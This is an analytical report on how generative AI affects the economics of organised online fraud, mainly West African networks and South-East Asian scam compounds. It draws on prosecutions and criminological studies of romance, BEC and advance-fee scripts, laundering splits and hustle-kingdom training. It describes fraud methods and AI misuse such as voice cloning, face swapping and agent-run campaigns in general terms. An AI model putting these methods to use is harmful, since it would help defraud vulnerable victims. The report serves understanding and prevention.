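# How Generative AI Changes the Economics of Organised Online Fraud

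## What organised online fraud is, and which tools are changing it

In organised online fraud, people work together repeatedly to deceive strangers over the internet and take their money. Such a group is a fraud network, whether or not anyone is in charge. Like any business, it has costs, staff and routines. Its work has four stages: reaching targets (first contact), winning them over (trust-building), asking them for money (the demand) and turning the payment into usable funds (cash-out). Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, pictures and video, can now do some of this work at very low cost. Other parts still require people, bank accounts and time.

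A case that reached sentencing in Virginia in March 2026 went through all four stages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ghanaian national sentenced to prison for two years for $1M romance scam* (2026), Emmanuel Gyasi and his partners met their victim through a dating profile for the fictitious "Jessica Morris" and carried on a romance in her name from about March to July 2022. They wrote that Morris had inherited gold bars worth $12 million and needed money for the fees on selling them. They then introduced a fictitious lawyer, "Steven Baggett", and promised that Morris would repay any loan with interest. The victim wired about $1.1 million to a bank account that Gyasi had opened and controlled, and managed to recall some of it, but the group still received over $750,000.

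The prosecutors did not mention AI in their account. Somebody had to write Morris's messages for months, and a person who writes or speaks to victims in this way is called an operator. The story about the gold bars was a script, a reusable story with ready replies that an operator follows. Gyasi received the stolen money in his own account. Many networks shift that risk to money mules, people whose bank accounts receive or pass on the proceeds.

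### The main frauds

The gold-bar story is an advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays fees to release a prize, inheritance or parcel that does not exist. Nigerians call it "419", after the section of the penal code that deals with fraud. *Scoping Study on Fraud Centres* (Button, Gilmour and colleagues, 2024), written for the UK Home Office, traces it to circular letters that Nigerian fraudsters living abroad sent in the 1980s. Fraudsters still use letters. The U.S. Department of Justice brought a case against a Nigerian, Tochukwu Nnebocha, who with his partners spent more than seven years posting hundreds of thousands of personalised letters to elderly Americans, each promising a multimillion-dollar inheritance from a bank in Spain.

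In romance fraud, an operator feigns love and uses the victim's affection to get money. This takes a great deal of labour. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian national sentenced to five years in prison* (2026), Franklin Nwadialo and his confederates did it for some 15 years and took about $3.5 million from eight victims. One victim believed for three years that the relationship with his invented persona was real. Operators can also change the pretext for demanding money once the victim is attached. In a Tennessee case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Men And Sudanese Woman Sentenced To Over 20 Years* (2025), a retired teacher thought he was courting a celebrity. Operators then posed as a former FBI director and a former attorney general and ordered him to pay to end an investigation. He sent five cheques worth $86,900, his life savings, to accomplices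 in the United States, and in October 2023 he killed himself.

In business email compromise (BEC), criminals trick a company by email into paying their account, usually by posing as someone its staff already trust. The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, describes the usual pattern. The criminals find out who handles payments, break into an email account and write in a senior executive's name with an urgent request to "correct" the payment details. In one case from Senegal, criminals tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, but the authorities froze the destination account.

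Romance-baiting starts like romance fraud but ends in a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. Because victims believe they are investing for their own benefit, they may pay repeatedly without the fraudster having to invent a sick relative or a customs fee. Fraudsters called it "pig butchering", comparing victims to pigs fattened for slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked police and the press to drop the phrase because it shames victims. Investment fraud as a whole, which includes romance-baiting, cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, compared with $3 billion for BEC and $929 million for romance fraud.

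Sextortion is a threat to publish intimate images, real or faked, unless the victim pays. Some offenders build a false relationship on social media, record an explicit video call and then demand money. Others send the threat in bulk to people they have never spoken to. Most of the 600,000 sextortion "detections" in INTERPOL's African report came from these bulk threats, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people paid. INTERPOL (2026) found in a global assessment that criminals now routinely build sextortion into romance and investment frauds.

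### Yahoo Boys and scam compounds

Nigerians commonly call online fraudsters, who are mostly young men, Yahoo Boys, after the Yahoo email accounts that the early ones used. Ghanaians call theirs Sakawa boys, though Sakawa strictly means using spiritual rites to help a fraud succeed. The journalist Carlos Barragan spent years with four Yahoo Boys in a poor suburb of Lagos for a book that came out in June 2026. They worked with a smartphone and an internet connection. According to the retelling in The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark's GDP*, a lawful job there might pay 25,000 naira a month, about $18, when a 50-kilogram bag of rice cost 30,000.

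Criminologists have studied West Africa closely partly because it has a long record of fraud and partly because governments in the victims' countries pay for the research. The UK's 2023 fraud strategy named India, Nigeria and Ghana as the places of highest risk, and the Home Office then commissioned interviews in all three. The University of Portsmouth (2025), whose researchers led that work, ranks Ghana and Nigeria far ahead of other countries as a source of fraud against high-income countries. That ranking deserves some caution, because the paper the university was announcing, *Factors influencing involvement in cyber-frauds in west Africa* (2025), rests on 36 interviews with fraudsters, police, officials and campaigners. Such interviews can explain why young men take up fraud (the paper treats economic pressure as the underlying cause, with role models and weak policing adding to it),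 but they cannot measure how much fraud each country produces. Whitty's *419*, an earlier review of the same literature, found that some social and historical factors matter but urged caution about explaining the crime by culture.

The research establishes fairly well how fraudsters organise their work. *Nigerian confraternities and mass cross-border fraud* (Button, Lazarus and colleagues, 2025) finds that Nigerian fraudsters mostly work in small, flexible groups or loose networks. Confraternities, the secret societies that grew out of Nigerian universities, also take part, though investigators dispute how much. People come and go, and a fraudster working alone may sit in an internet café full of others who share what they know.

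The scam compounds of South-East Asia work differently. The United Nations estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations, and *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), published by UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, notes that traffickers brought many of them from dozens of countries. Most of these people answered false job advertisements. In the fortified compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, they handle several phones at once from early morning until midnight. Managers beat those who miss their targets, and buying their freedom typically costs more than $50,000. Yahoo Boys and compound managers therefore probably benefit from AI in different ways. A Yahoo Boy controls his own time, so a tool that writes for him lets him court more people at once. Compound managers have a captive staff, which software can make more productive, monitor or perhaps replace.

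The geographical line between the two is less clear than it was. In INTERPOL's survey of 36 African countries, 72 per cent reported scam centres, though that includes the 14 per cent that called them only "slightly present". A quarter of the countries called them very or extremely present. The responses are based on police perceptions, and nobody has inspected the reported sites.

Fraud on this scale occurs in more than two regions. Call centres in India have defrauded people by telephone since the 2000s, when they grew up alongside the country's lawful IT services industry. In April 2026 American, Chinese and Dubai police raided nine fraud centres in the United Arab Emirates and arrested 276 people. The security company TrendAI traced 70 per cent of the African business email compromise activity it detected in 2025 to South Africa and 29 per cent to Nigeria.

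In each of these countries the offenders are a small minority of the population, although nobody has a good count. Barragan asked dozens of scammers, and most guessed that 60 to 80 per cent of young men in Lagos do some kind of online fraud. The head of Nigeria's anti-fraud agency gave a similar figure in 2023. Neither figure comes from a survey, and people who spend their days among fraudsters are likely to overestimate how common fraud is. Even if the guess were right, it would apply only to young men in one city. The 300,000 people working in fraud in South-East Asia are in a region of well over 600 million, and many of them are foreigners who cannot leave.

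### What the AI tools do

A language model is an AI system, such as those behind chatbots, that writes text in reply to text. Its most obvious use in fraud is to write the operator's side of a conversation, including in languages the operator cannot speak. The best evidence for this comes from South-East Asia. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation working with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined two sets of software that they used. One used language models to help translate messages in over 100 languages. It also included a role-play chatbot that users could load with knowledge of a particular industry, which may allow someone with little schooling to pose as, say, an engineer. The other could answer messages automatically across 15 platforms and also analysed the workers' behaviour.

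Voice cloning makes speech sound as if it came from another person. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams* reports that INTERPOL found tools for sale that need only a few moments of genuine audio or video. In a BEC fraud, a criminal could use a cloned voice to pose as a director and confirm the new bank details by phone to a doubtful accountant.

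Face swapping lets fraudsters imitate another person on live video, as voice cloning does in sound. They can use it on the video call that a wary victim asks for before sending money. Prosecutors in Ohio allege something close to this against Frederick Kumi, a Ghanaian influencer known as Abu Trica. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ghanaian National Extradited to U.S.* (2026), they accuse his network of taking more than $8 million from over 80 elderly Americans with stories of inherited gold or diamonds, much like the one Gyasi's group told. They say he used "AI-driven video platforms" to appear as invented women. The Ghanaian Times' *Abu Trica pleads not guilty to U.S. fraud charges* (2026) reports that Kumi pleaded not guilty in July 2026. He has until 15 December to reach a plea deal or go to trial, according to Ghana MMA's *Ghanaian Socialite Abu Trica Given December Deadline to Strike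 Deal* (2026). Even by the prosecutors' account, the video replaced only part of the labour, because associates in Ghana still talked to victims by phone and encrypted app, and money mules in Ghana and contacts among Ghanaian immigrants in the United States still moved the payments.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. It could, for example, search public information about many companies, work out who pays the invoices at each and draft a separate email to every one of them. According to INTERPOL's global assessment, agents can plan and run complete fraud campaigns. The European's *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime* lists these steps from the assessment: gathering information, stealing passwords, choosing targets, setting the size of a ransom and writing tailored messages. The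 list describes what agents can do, but it does not count the campaigns that criminals have run this way or include collecting the money.

Collecting the money is still difficult. An investigator in South Africa told Button and colleagues that no individual could launder fraud proceeds on a global scale alone, because "you need people in other countries to open up bank accounts". Better writing would not have prevented the losses in two cases. Gyasi's group talked its victim into sending about $1.1 million but lost up to a third of it when the victim recalled transfers, and the Senegalese fraudsters lost their $7.9 million when an account was frozen.

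Suppose a fraud network's operators can keep up fifty conversations, and its accounts can receive five large payments a month before a bank closes them. Software that lets the network hold five thousand conversations gives it more people to choose from, and perhaps richer victims, but it can still receive only five payments a month. Another network might have spare accounts but too few people willing to pay a stranger. The effect of making one input to a fraud nearly free therefore depends on which of the other inputs sets the limit.

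## How West African fraud groups divide the work and the money

Whoever controls the scarcest input to a fraud can ask for a large part of the proceeds, so how fraudsters split the money gives some idea of which work is hardest to replace. The evidence is thin, because most investigations stop at the person who wrote the emails. Lusthaus, Holt and colleagues (2025, *The evolution of Nigerian cybercrime*) went further and reconstructed two networks of Nigerians who mostly lived in or near London. For each network, they interviewed at least one investigator and read police and court files from a finished prosecution. The two networks come from a set of ten cybercrime cases in which the researchers deliberately included Nigerian offenders, so it is unclear how typical they are. Several of the most useful details also rest on one investigator's memory.

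### A lottery fraud

In the early 2010s the first network posted letters to people in the United States telling them they had won a lottery. The letters carried convincing logos and named an "agent" to contact. The agent asked for a fee of just under $300 and then found reasons for further payments, such as a blocked cheque that had to be reissued. If victims could not pay in full, the agent took what they had and claimed to lend them the rest. Some victims kept paying for several years, until they had nothing left. The network chose vulnerable people, including the elderly, partly from lists of past fraud victims. It had at least hundreds of victims and seems to have taken millions.

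Police discovered the fraud by accident. American officers had arrested a European who sold access to a network of infected computers, and payments to him led to a buyer in Britain. British police expected a simple hacking case, but when they arrested the buyer they found detailed records of fraud victims, with names, addresses, payments and personal details such as children and dogs. Keeping these records is clerical work that a language model connected to a store of past messages could do for far more victims than one person can.

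The buyer was one of about ten people whom an investigator called "lieutenants". Each managed a separate list of victims. Those in London were close friends who worked as equals, and when a victim wanted to speak to the boss, one of them would play that role for another. Above them was a "chairman" in Nigeria, who emailed all of them so that they told the same story, and gave advice and orders as needed. Lusthaus and colleagues give no figure for his share of the money.

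Girlfriends and their friends provided female voices for calls, and some also served as money mules. The lieutenants rewarded them with presents and parties. One lieutenant hired a hotel for his birthday, arrived by helicopter and spent freely on the women whose help he needed. The researchers found little violence, though somebody followed one female mule home and intimidated her.

Victims were the network's cheapest helpers. The agent offered lower "fees" to a victim who would open a business account and name him as joint holder, then moved other victims' money through it. These account holders knew only the agent's invented name and believed that the payments were ordinary fees and taxes, so they could tell the police very little. Persuasion and cash-out are therefore not entirely separate problems. An operator who is good at keeping victims' trust can sometimes get bank accounts from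 them as well as payments, so lowering the cost of conversation could slightly ease the shortage of accounts. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because each account is in a real person's name and lasts only until a bank or a relative notices.

Keeping a victim's trust over years also constrained the fraudsters. The arrested lieutenant changed his phone numbers and email addresses to protect himself, but changing them too often made victims suspicious. After his arrest he resumed work at a new address with new phones. He blamed everything on a mule herder who had died, but eventually went to prison. Some of his colleagues kept working.

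### An invoice fraud and its launderers

The second investigation began five years later with a single BEC fraud of £30,000, which the police gave to a junior investigator as a training exercise. The man behind it turned out to have committed dozens of others. He was part of a wider network of about 30 people, or at least 30 online aliases. The case files document losses of about £500,000, and by one estimate the whole network had tried to take several million.

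He had more than 1.5 million email addresses and wrote to hundreds of thousands of people, posing as companies such as Dropbox and PayPal, hoping they would type their passwords into a copied website. Very few did, but that could still give him thousands of email accounts to search for invoices. He then judged which companies were worth the effort, took a real invoice, changed the bank details to those of an account his partner controlled, and asked for payment.

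An investigator believed that these payment requests worked about half the time, despite poor English and a noticeable change of style. Lusthaus and colleagues could not verify this from the case files, and it may well be too high, since police hear more about frauds that succeed than about emails that an accountant deleted. If it is roughly right, better writing at this step could at most have doubled his income. The requests persuaded companies mainly because they used a genuine invoice and arrived when the company expected to pay one. The greater waste was earlier, in the hundreds of thousands of messages that produced nothing and the thousands of mailboxes that one man had to read. Software that could read those mailboxes quickly would have helped him more than software that improved his writing.

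The fraudster generally kept 60 per cent of the money. The leader of the money-laundering team took the other 40 per cent and paid his mules out of it, which left him with perhaps 20 per cent. If the £30,000 fraud followed these terms, the fraudster received £18,000 and the launderer £12,000, of which about £6,000 went to the people below him. The team broke payments into sums of £1,000, so £30,000 meant around thirty withdrawals, for which those people were paid roughly £200 per withdrawal. That last figure is calculated from rough percentages, but it gives a sense of what it cost to hire someone with a bank account.

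Forty pence in every pound therefore went to people who never wrote to the victim. Even if reading and writing cost a fraudster nothing, he would still owe that share, and he might owe more. If language models allow many more people to run invoice frauds while the number of usable accounts stays the same, launderers can choose whom to work for and raise their price. They could also start running the frauds themselves and keep all the money. Neither development appears in the British cases, which predate these tools, but both follow from the way the partners split the proceeds.

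The two men dealt with each other as partners, but the fraudster wanted the largest payment he could get, while the launderer worried about amounts that a bank would notice. The launderer had moved into fraud from dealing in drugs and guns, had served time in prison and had a reputation for violence. He knew how to manage large amounts of cash and keep a team in line, and the investigator guessed that he had switched to fraud because it was safer and paid better.

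About ten of the fraudsters formed a core group that kept in regular contact. They sometimes sat together in one flat with their laptops, sharing tips and trying to outdo one another. It helped a newcomer if a core member vouched for him. The fraudsters knew each other in person, although the investigator had expected them to meet in online forums, and the main fraudster and the launderer attended the same church. A woman known as "Auntie" gave advice and settled quarrels, and some of the men seemed to be afraid of her. Nobody knows whether she took a share of the money. The police left her out of their files to keep the story simple for the jury, which shows that court records can omit the people who hold a network together.

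To test whether the British pair was unusual, Lusthaus and colleagues read the US Department of Justice's announcements of 15 prosecutions from 2017 to 2021. At least six involved BEC, at least six involved claiming tax refunds in other people's names, and only one directly mentioned advance-fee fraud. In at least ten, key offenders lived outside Nigeria. The researchers take this as evidence that Nigerian offenders have moved on to more complex frauds and often work abroad. But federal prosecutors probably prefer cases with large losses and suspects they can arrest, so a man in Lagos who writes to pensioners is less likely to appear in their announcements. American courts have continued to hear cases involving inheritance letters and gold-bar romance scams since then. The researchers sorted the cases by type of fraud, location and sophistication, so their results don't show whether a 60/40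 split is common.

### Roles and pay that change with each job

The criminologist Suleman Lazarus served as an expert witness in a court case in an undisclosed Western country. Prosecutors had identified the defendant as the leader of a BEC syndicate affiliated with Black Axe, the best-known of the confraternities. According to *How do the cybercriminals behind business email compromise fraud operate?* (2025), a feature from LSE, where Lazarus is a visiting fellow, the man at first repeated what he had told his lawyers and the authorities. He spoke more openly once Lazarus showed that he understood the "business" codes the man had broken. Lazarus then interviewed him in sessions of about four hours and compared his account with tapped phone records.

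The man described three main jobs in a BEC fraud. Handlers recruited the money mules, often international students. Managers ran the business side and dealt with whoever had supplied the information or broken into the company's email. Conduits passed messages between handlers and managers. People switched between these jobs from one fraud to the next, and someone could lead one operation while taking a subordinate part in another. Pay also varied, depending on how much each person's contribution was worth to that particular fraud, so managers did not necessarily get the largest share.

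This is compatible with the fixed split in the British invoice fraud, where two men worked together repeatedly and had settled on terms. If most networks bargain afresh each time, however, a good writer's share should fall as soon as his partners can use AI to produce a convincing email without him, while someone with a reliable company account would lose nothing.

All of this comes from one offender, whom prosecutors call a leader and who therefore benefits from describing a group without leaders. Lazarus acknowledges that the man may have distorted his story to protect himself. The phone records are a partial check at best, since Lazarus also argues that such records are easy to misread without an insider to explain them. Lazarus's conclusion, "I saw no evidence for any hierarchical structure", is good evidence about how this man's BEC jobs worked but weak evidence about Black Axe as a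 whole.

### Educated and less educated fraudsters

*The bifurcation of the Nigerian cybercriminals* (Lazarus and Okolorie, 2019) draws on interviews with 40 staff of Nigeria's main anti-fraud agency, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC). Okolorie, an EFCC officer, interviewed 26 investigators and 14 prosecutors among his colleagues. Most of them divided Yahoo Boys into two kinds. "Digital" ones have a university education, get programmers to build malicious software for them and know senior bank staff. They launder money through music labels and other businesses. "Analogue" ones often left school early, send scam emails in bulk and buy ready-made programs. They know junior bank clerks at most, and they turn more often to spiritualists, who cast spells on victims' photographs.

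One investigator said that corrupt technical staff in a bank take 15 per cent of each transaction for lifting the limit on what a company's account can receive. That is one officer's figure, but like the London launderer's 40 per cent, it is a large payment for access to the banking system.

Lazarus and Okolorie write that fraudsters need technical expertise and good English to succeed. Language models now provide a fair amount of both, so an "analogue" fraudster with a phone could close much of the gap with the better-educated group in writing and some of it in software. He would still not know anyone who administers a bank's network. The better-educated group also made friends at university, and those friends may be a more lasting advantage than their skills.

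The division may be too neat. The officers mainly know the people they arrest, and the two researchers searched the interviews for categories taken from earlier studies, including university education and the use of magic. Ten of the 40 officers did not support the split by education. The officers also said that graduates are harder to catch, but *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* (Soares and Lazarus, 2024) reports that 74 per cent of the 50 men in the EFCC files were students and another 16 per cent were graduates. If less educated men are easier to catch, they ought to make up more than a tenth of the convicts. There may be fewer of them than the officers think, or the agency may look for suspects near universities.

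Criminologists have interviewed Ivorian as well as Nigerian fraudsters. *Unravelling the organisation of ivorian cyberfraudsters* (Cretu-Adatte, Azi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the "brouteurs" of Côte d'Ivoire, who specialise in romance fraud and sextortion, form networks or organised crime groups. Lazarus cites it as finding no hierarchy in how the offenders work together or share profits. For a companion paper, *How do Ivorian Cyberfraudsters Manage Their Criminal Proceeds?* (Cretu-Adatte, Zbinden and colleagues, 2024), Swiss and Ivorian researchers interviewed fraudsters, police and experts about what happens to the money. Lusthaus and colleagues cite the Ivorian research among studies that found offenders spending on luxury goods, small businesses and computer equipment. The spending on computer equipment suggests that some fraudsters reinvest in their tools, and a subscription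 to an AI service would be a small extra expense.

### Who, if anyone, is in charge

Most criminologists who study online fraud describe loose networks. The criminologist David Wall argued in *Dis-organised Crime* that online crime in general follows a different logic from offline crime and that its groups are distributed, without a chain of command. The two London networks fit this fairly well, since the fraudsters in both ran their own operations. The case for stronger organisation rests mainly on evidence that Button and colleagues collected from police officers who have followed the money into the confraternities. The researchers' wider project included 44 interviews, but they used only those that touched on Nigeria and confraternities, and many of the people they asked knew little about the subject.

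An Irish officer said his force had examined 40 or 50 phones and found an almost identical form on them, which new money mules fill in with their bank details. Belgian police investigating prostitution and trafficking had found the same form. The Irish phones also contained discussions of percentages and messages about a "chairman", who was usually in Nigeria. An officer based in South Africa said that 162 seized devices contained evidence of calls, social ties and payments linking confraternity members abroad. He had identified Black Axe members in 38 countries, who helped each other with visas and laundering and met at yearly conferences. He said members also attended one another's trials, noted the police methods revealed in court and circulated them as a warning.

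Other interviewees were doubtful. A campaigner who takes down fraudulent websites thought the press had exaggerated Black Axe's importance and that small groups of young men simply borrow the famous name. The officer in South Africa himself complained that people now attribute every Nigerian fraud to Black Axe, and he insisted on proof of membership. Even proof can be confusing, as when Irish police stopped a man who had attended a Black Axe meeting in Germany but was carrying another confraternity's rules on a memory stick.

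A leader called "chairman" does not necessarily belong to a confraternity either. Lusthaus and colleagues report a chairman in the lottery fraud without tying him to one, and the head of a hustle kingdom, a house where recruits learn fraud, may also use the title. Hustle kingdoms do have a hierarchy, which is sometimes coercive according to The African Mirror's *Forced labour in West African cybercrime academies*, but Button and colleagues say that it tends to dissolve once the recruits have learned the trade.

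Each side has looked at a different part of the business. Interviews with offenders and files from single prosecutions can show how a team ran a fraud, but they cannot rule out someone above the team. For example, the police halted the London invoice investigation before they could tell whether that network had a chairman. Seized phones can show that confraternity members in many countries move money for one another, but not what proportion of fraud passes through confraternities, because officers looking for members seize members' phones. The large sums interviewees mentioned, such as $220 million laundered by one Cape Town branch between 2017 and 2022, have the same weakness, and no published accounts support them. Button and colleagues accept the evidence on laundering but conclude that it would be premature to call confraternities the central issue.

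The two pictures are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. Lazarus's offender said that people in a BEC fraud often do not know their partners' real names or whereabouts, but that this changes when fellow members of Black Axe recommend each other. A team that lacked a skill in one region could find someone elsewhere through the confraternity. Some members also used violence and ritual threats against partners who might break an agreement. Such a confraternity serves more to introduce partners and enforce deals than to employ people, which is useful to those who must trust strangers with large payments and cannot sue them.

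A network of independent fraudsters has no manager who could decide to replace staff with software. Each fraudster chooses his own tools, keeps the savings and may share tips with his friends, as the London group did. The introductions, vouching and threats that hold these arrangements together involve very little writing that a language model could take over.

The table combines the roles that Lusthaus and colleagues, Lazarus, and Lazarus and Okolorie describe. One person often fills several roles. The entries on skill are partly inferred from the tasks, and "not known" means none of these studies reports the pay.

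| Role | Task | Skill needed | How the role is paid | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or "lieutenant" | Keeps a list of victims, writes to them and calls them | Persuasion, patience, good records, usually English | Keeps the takings after paying launderers | Text and voice |
| Invoice fraudster | Gets into email accounts, picks companies, alters invoices | Some technical skill, judgement about which firms will pay | About 60 per cent in the London case | Text |
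| Supplier of tools and data | Sells address lists, malicious software or access to infected computers | Programming or hacking | Price per sale | Text, mostly code |
| Extra voice | Plays the "boss" or a woman on calls | A suitable voice and composure | Favours in return, gifts, parties | Voice |
| Chairman | Keeps the story consistent, gives advice and orders | Experience and authority | Not known | Text and social trust |
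| Mediator, such as "Auntie" | Advises fraudsters and settles quarrels | Standing in the group | Not known | Social trust |
| Leader of the laundering team | Supplies accounts, moves and divides payments, controls the team | Knowledge of banks, authority, sometimes a reputation for violence | About 40 per cent in the London case, perhaps 20 after paying others | Social trust and physical presence |
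| Mule herder or handler | Recruits mules and collects cash from them | Local contacts | A share of the launderers' part, or a sum agreed for each job | Social trust and physical presence |
| Money mule | Opens or lends an account, withdraws money | Identity papers that satisfy a bank | A small cut; victims who serve as mules get lower "fees" | Physical presence |
| Corrupt bank employee | Lifts limits or ignores suspicious payments | A job inside the bank | 15 per cent per transaction, by one officer's account | Social trust and physical presence |

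## Scripts, training and changes of method

Operators usually work from a script that gives them a character to play, an order for their requests, and answers to common questions from victims. The more of a fraud a fraudster can write down in advance as instructions a person could follow, the easier it is to give the work to software.

### How a romance script works

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013), the psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 people, all but one in the UK, whom fraudsters had courted online. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000, and the false relationships had lasted between a couple of months and three years. She divides the fraud into seven stages. The victim hopes to find a partner, sees a profile that looks ideal, and then goes through a long period of "grooming", in which the fraudster builds intimacy and trust. Then come the first real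 demand, further demands, in a few cases sexual exploitation by webcam, and often a second fraud against the same person. She had earlier counted five stages in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, so the number depends on how finely one divides the process.

The persona has to be attractive but unable to meet in person. Several of the women believed they were writing to an American soldier in Iraq. Online daters usually meet within weeks, but they don't expect that of a soldier abroad, so the operator can keep the conversation going for months. Most of the labour goes into these conversations. One woman talked to her supposed partner for about two hours every night and received an email from him every morning.

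The demands depended on how the victim responded. Most operators began by asking for a gift or a small sum, then asked for more once the victim had agreed. Others went straight to an emergency. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a weekend after about a month of courtship, during which the operator had asked what savings she had. A man who could not afford £2,000 for an airfare sent half. If a victim refused, the operator went back to courting and tried again later.

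Victims checked what they heard, so operators needed material to satisfy them, such as boarding passes and letters with copied logos. Operators also brought in lawyers, doctors and diplomats to confirm the story. One woman thought it odd that an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, and the operator told her that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work. Friends or relatives had warned most victims at some point. Whitty attributes the victims' persistence to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one away.

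After a first payment, operators invented new emergencies, in most cases until the police told the victim the truth. Even then, some posed as a West African police officer who could recover the lost money for a couple of thousand pounds. Others confessed to the fraud and claimed to have fallen in love with the victim while committing it.

Whitty found her interviewees through the police and an earlier survey, and most had paid, so her model describes frauds that worked and can't show how often scripts fail. One man's experience suggests why some do. He broke off with a fraudster who asked for money after two weeks, but still trusted another who had waited over a year to ask. Whitty attributes this to skill in grooming, but patience would explain it equally well, and a program could keep up a long deception at a much lower cost than a human operator.

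### How fraudsters pass scripts on

The most detailed record of scripts in use is *Scattered Canary* (2019), a report by Agari, a company that sells email protection. It traces eleven years of a Nigerian group that specialised in BEC. The group's members kept "formats", text documents of ready-made messages, and sent them to one another singly or in collections. One format held 26 templates for several different frauds against companies.

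Fraudsters share such material readily. According to Trend Micro and INTERPOL's *Cybercrime in West Africa*, they tell each other which frauds pay and what sort of person falls for them, and beginners learn the trade this way. Some of the teaching has moved to social media. ABC News' *Meta takes down thousands of Facebook accounts running sextortion scams from Nigeria* describes groups and pages that tried to recruit and train new fraudsters, and ITWeb Africa's *Meta removes 63,000 Nigerian accounts linked to cybercrime* (2024) reports that fraudsters also used accounts to hand out blackmail scripts. Recruits also learn a vocabulary. Both London networks called their victims "clients". Lazarus (2026) found the same word in court archives and argues in *‘Funds Left Delaware in the Morning’* that it lets offenders think of fraud as ordinary business.

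Long before language models existed, operators could produce the opening message of a fraud at almost no cost by copying a format. A format is much less useful when a victim replies with something its author did not foresee, like the question about the airline. The operator then has to think of an answer that fits everything he has said before, and a language model is more likely to save him effort there than in the opening message.

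### Hustle kingdoms

Some recruits learn from a friend, while others move into a hustle kingdom. Lazarus and Soares (2025), in *From Business Centres to Hustle Kingdoms*, describe these as houses where a "chairman" charges no fee, trains recruits for one to six months and then takes a share of what they earn. Recruiters attract young men by showing off money. When Nigerian authorities raided a house in Abuja in 2022, they found 16 boys in training and confiscated the operator's two luxury cars, according to ADF Magazine's *Nigeria's Hustle Kingdom Trains Future Generations of Cybercriminals* (2024). Lazarus and Soares also cite fieldwork in which some mothers found mentors for their sons and paid for lawyers when the police caught them.

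*Pathways, pressure, and profit* (2025) examines one of these houses, a five-bedroom duplex in Akwa Ibom, in southern Nigeria, using the EFCC's files on the conviction of the owner and his students. According to the University of the Western Cape's summary of the research, most recruits were aged 16 to 23, had only a secondary education and had come through friends or relatives. They received food, a bed and lessons in romance fraud, BEC and taking over social media accounts. The paper presents the academy mainly as a way for young men with few lawful sources of income to make money.

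In a second study of EFCC conviction files, *Degrees of entrapment in Hustle Kingdoms*, Lazarus, Soares and Button (2026) examined a case with 12 defendants and found that learners who had joined willingly could not easily leave. According to Lazarus's summary in The African Mirror, the chairman let them out only for a few approved purposes and banned them from calling anyone. He fed them but gave them no money, and a 25-year-old said he would learn his percentage only after the payments had come in. An 18-year-old said the chairman had sworn that anyone who broke the rules, and their family, would suffer lasting spiritual harm. He backed this threat with oaths of juju, a traditional West African spiritual practice that people also use for healing. Many of the learners believed such oaths work, so he had little need to lock them in.

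Defendants have a reason to say they were forced, but these statements come from the prosecution's own files, and the researchers also talked to three officers on the case and watched the hearings. One of the three researchers, Soares, is an EFCC officer. The researchers propose a spectrum from willing offender to captive, with the South-East Asian compounds nearer the captive end. One case cannot show how common such treatment is in West Africa.

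The people in the academies may also differ from those in the university networks. Lazarus and Soares mention 12 people jailed by the EFCC, probably the same defendants. None had been to university, and two had finished only primary school. Most of the 50 convicted romance fraudsters in an earlier study by Soares and Lazarus were students.

### Why this work suits software

If a teenager with a secondary education can learn a job in a few months, largely by copying, most of what he needs to know already exists as text. The same division of labour appears in foreign-run operations in Nigeria. In December 2024 the EFCC arrested 792 people in a seven-storey building in Lagos, among them Nigerians, Chinese and Filipinos. Lazarus and Soares report that such syndicates require little more than basic typing from Nigerian recruits, teach them to impersonate someone and open a conversation, and leave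 the financial part to senior people. The recruits' part is easier to automate. A program can store the persona's biography and each victim's answers, and choose the next branch of the script. Experiments on chatbots can test whether it keeps a victim's trust as well as a person does.

A chairman who replaced his trainees with AI would save little in wages, since he pays them nothing until they earn. He would save on their food and rent, avoid months of teaching, and no longer risk neighbours noticing a house full of young men awake at odd hours. A beginner could ask a language model for the advice he now gets from a mentor, but he would still lack the other things a chairman provides. The Nigerian files suggest that these include a way to get paid, because the chairman knew what money had come in before the learners did.

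### From letters to sextortion

The stories fraudsters tell have changed much less than the tools they use to tell them. Lazarus and Soares trace the fraud back to colonial Nigeria, where letter writers pretended to have diamonds and gold for sale. Gyasi's group was still using a gold story in 2022.

In the 1980s and 1990s, fraudsters worked from "business centres". A chairman, often a graduate or a dropout, rented an office, hired a secretary and had junior fraudsters write to, telephone and fax people abroad. Lazarus and Soares link the rise of these offices to falling oil prices and austerity, which left many graduates without work. Their argument rests largely on timing and on the sociological theory that people who cannot get rich lawfully look for other ways. It explains why recruits were available better than why they chose this method.

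Email then eliminated postage and fax costs, which is probably enough to explain the move online. None of these researchers names a countermeasure that drove fraudsters to stop using the post. The London lottery group was still mailing letters in the early 2010s, perhaps because letters do not pass through spam filters.

Whitty dates online romance fraud to about 2007 or 2008 and sees its roots in the postal frauds. The likely cause is that dating sites gave fraudsters a supply of people who wanted to hear from strangers, although she does not test this. The leader of Agari's group, whom the company calls Alpha, took up romance fraud in 2010 after two years under a mentor on Craigslist, an American classified advertising site. He wrote to sellers there and passed their addresses to the mentor, who sent them forged cheques for more than the price. Sellers who believed the story deposited the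 cheque and forwarded the difference. Alpha exchanged over 1,900 emails in 15 months. If Agari's estimate of eight victims a month is right, that is about 16 per victim, a short exchange that suited a beginner.

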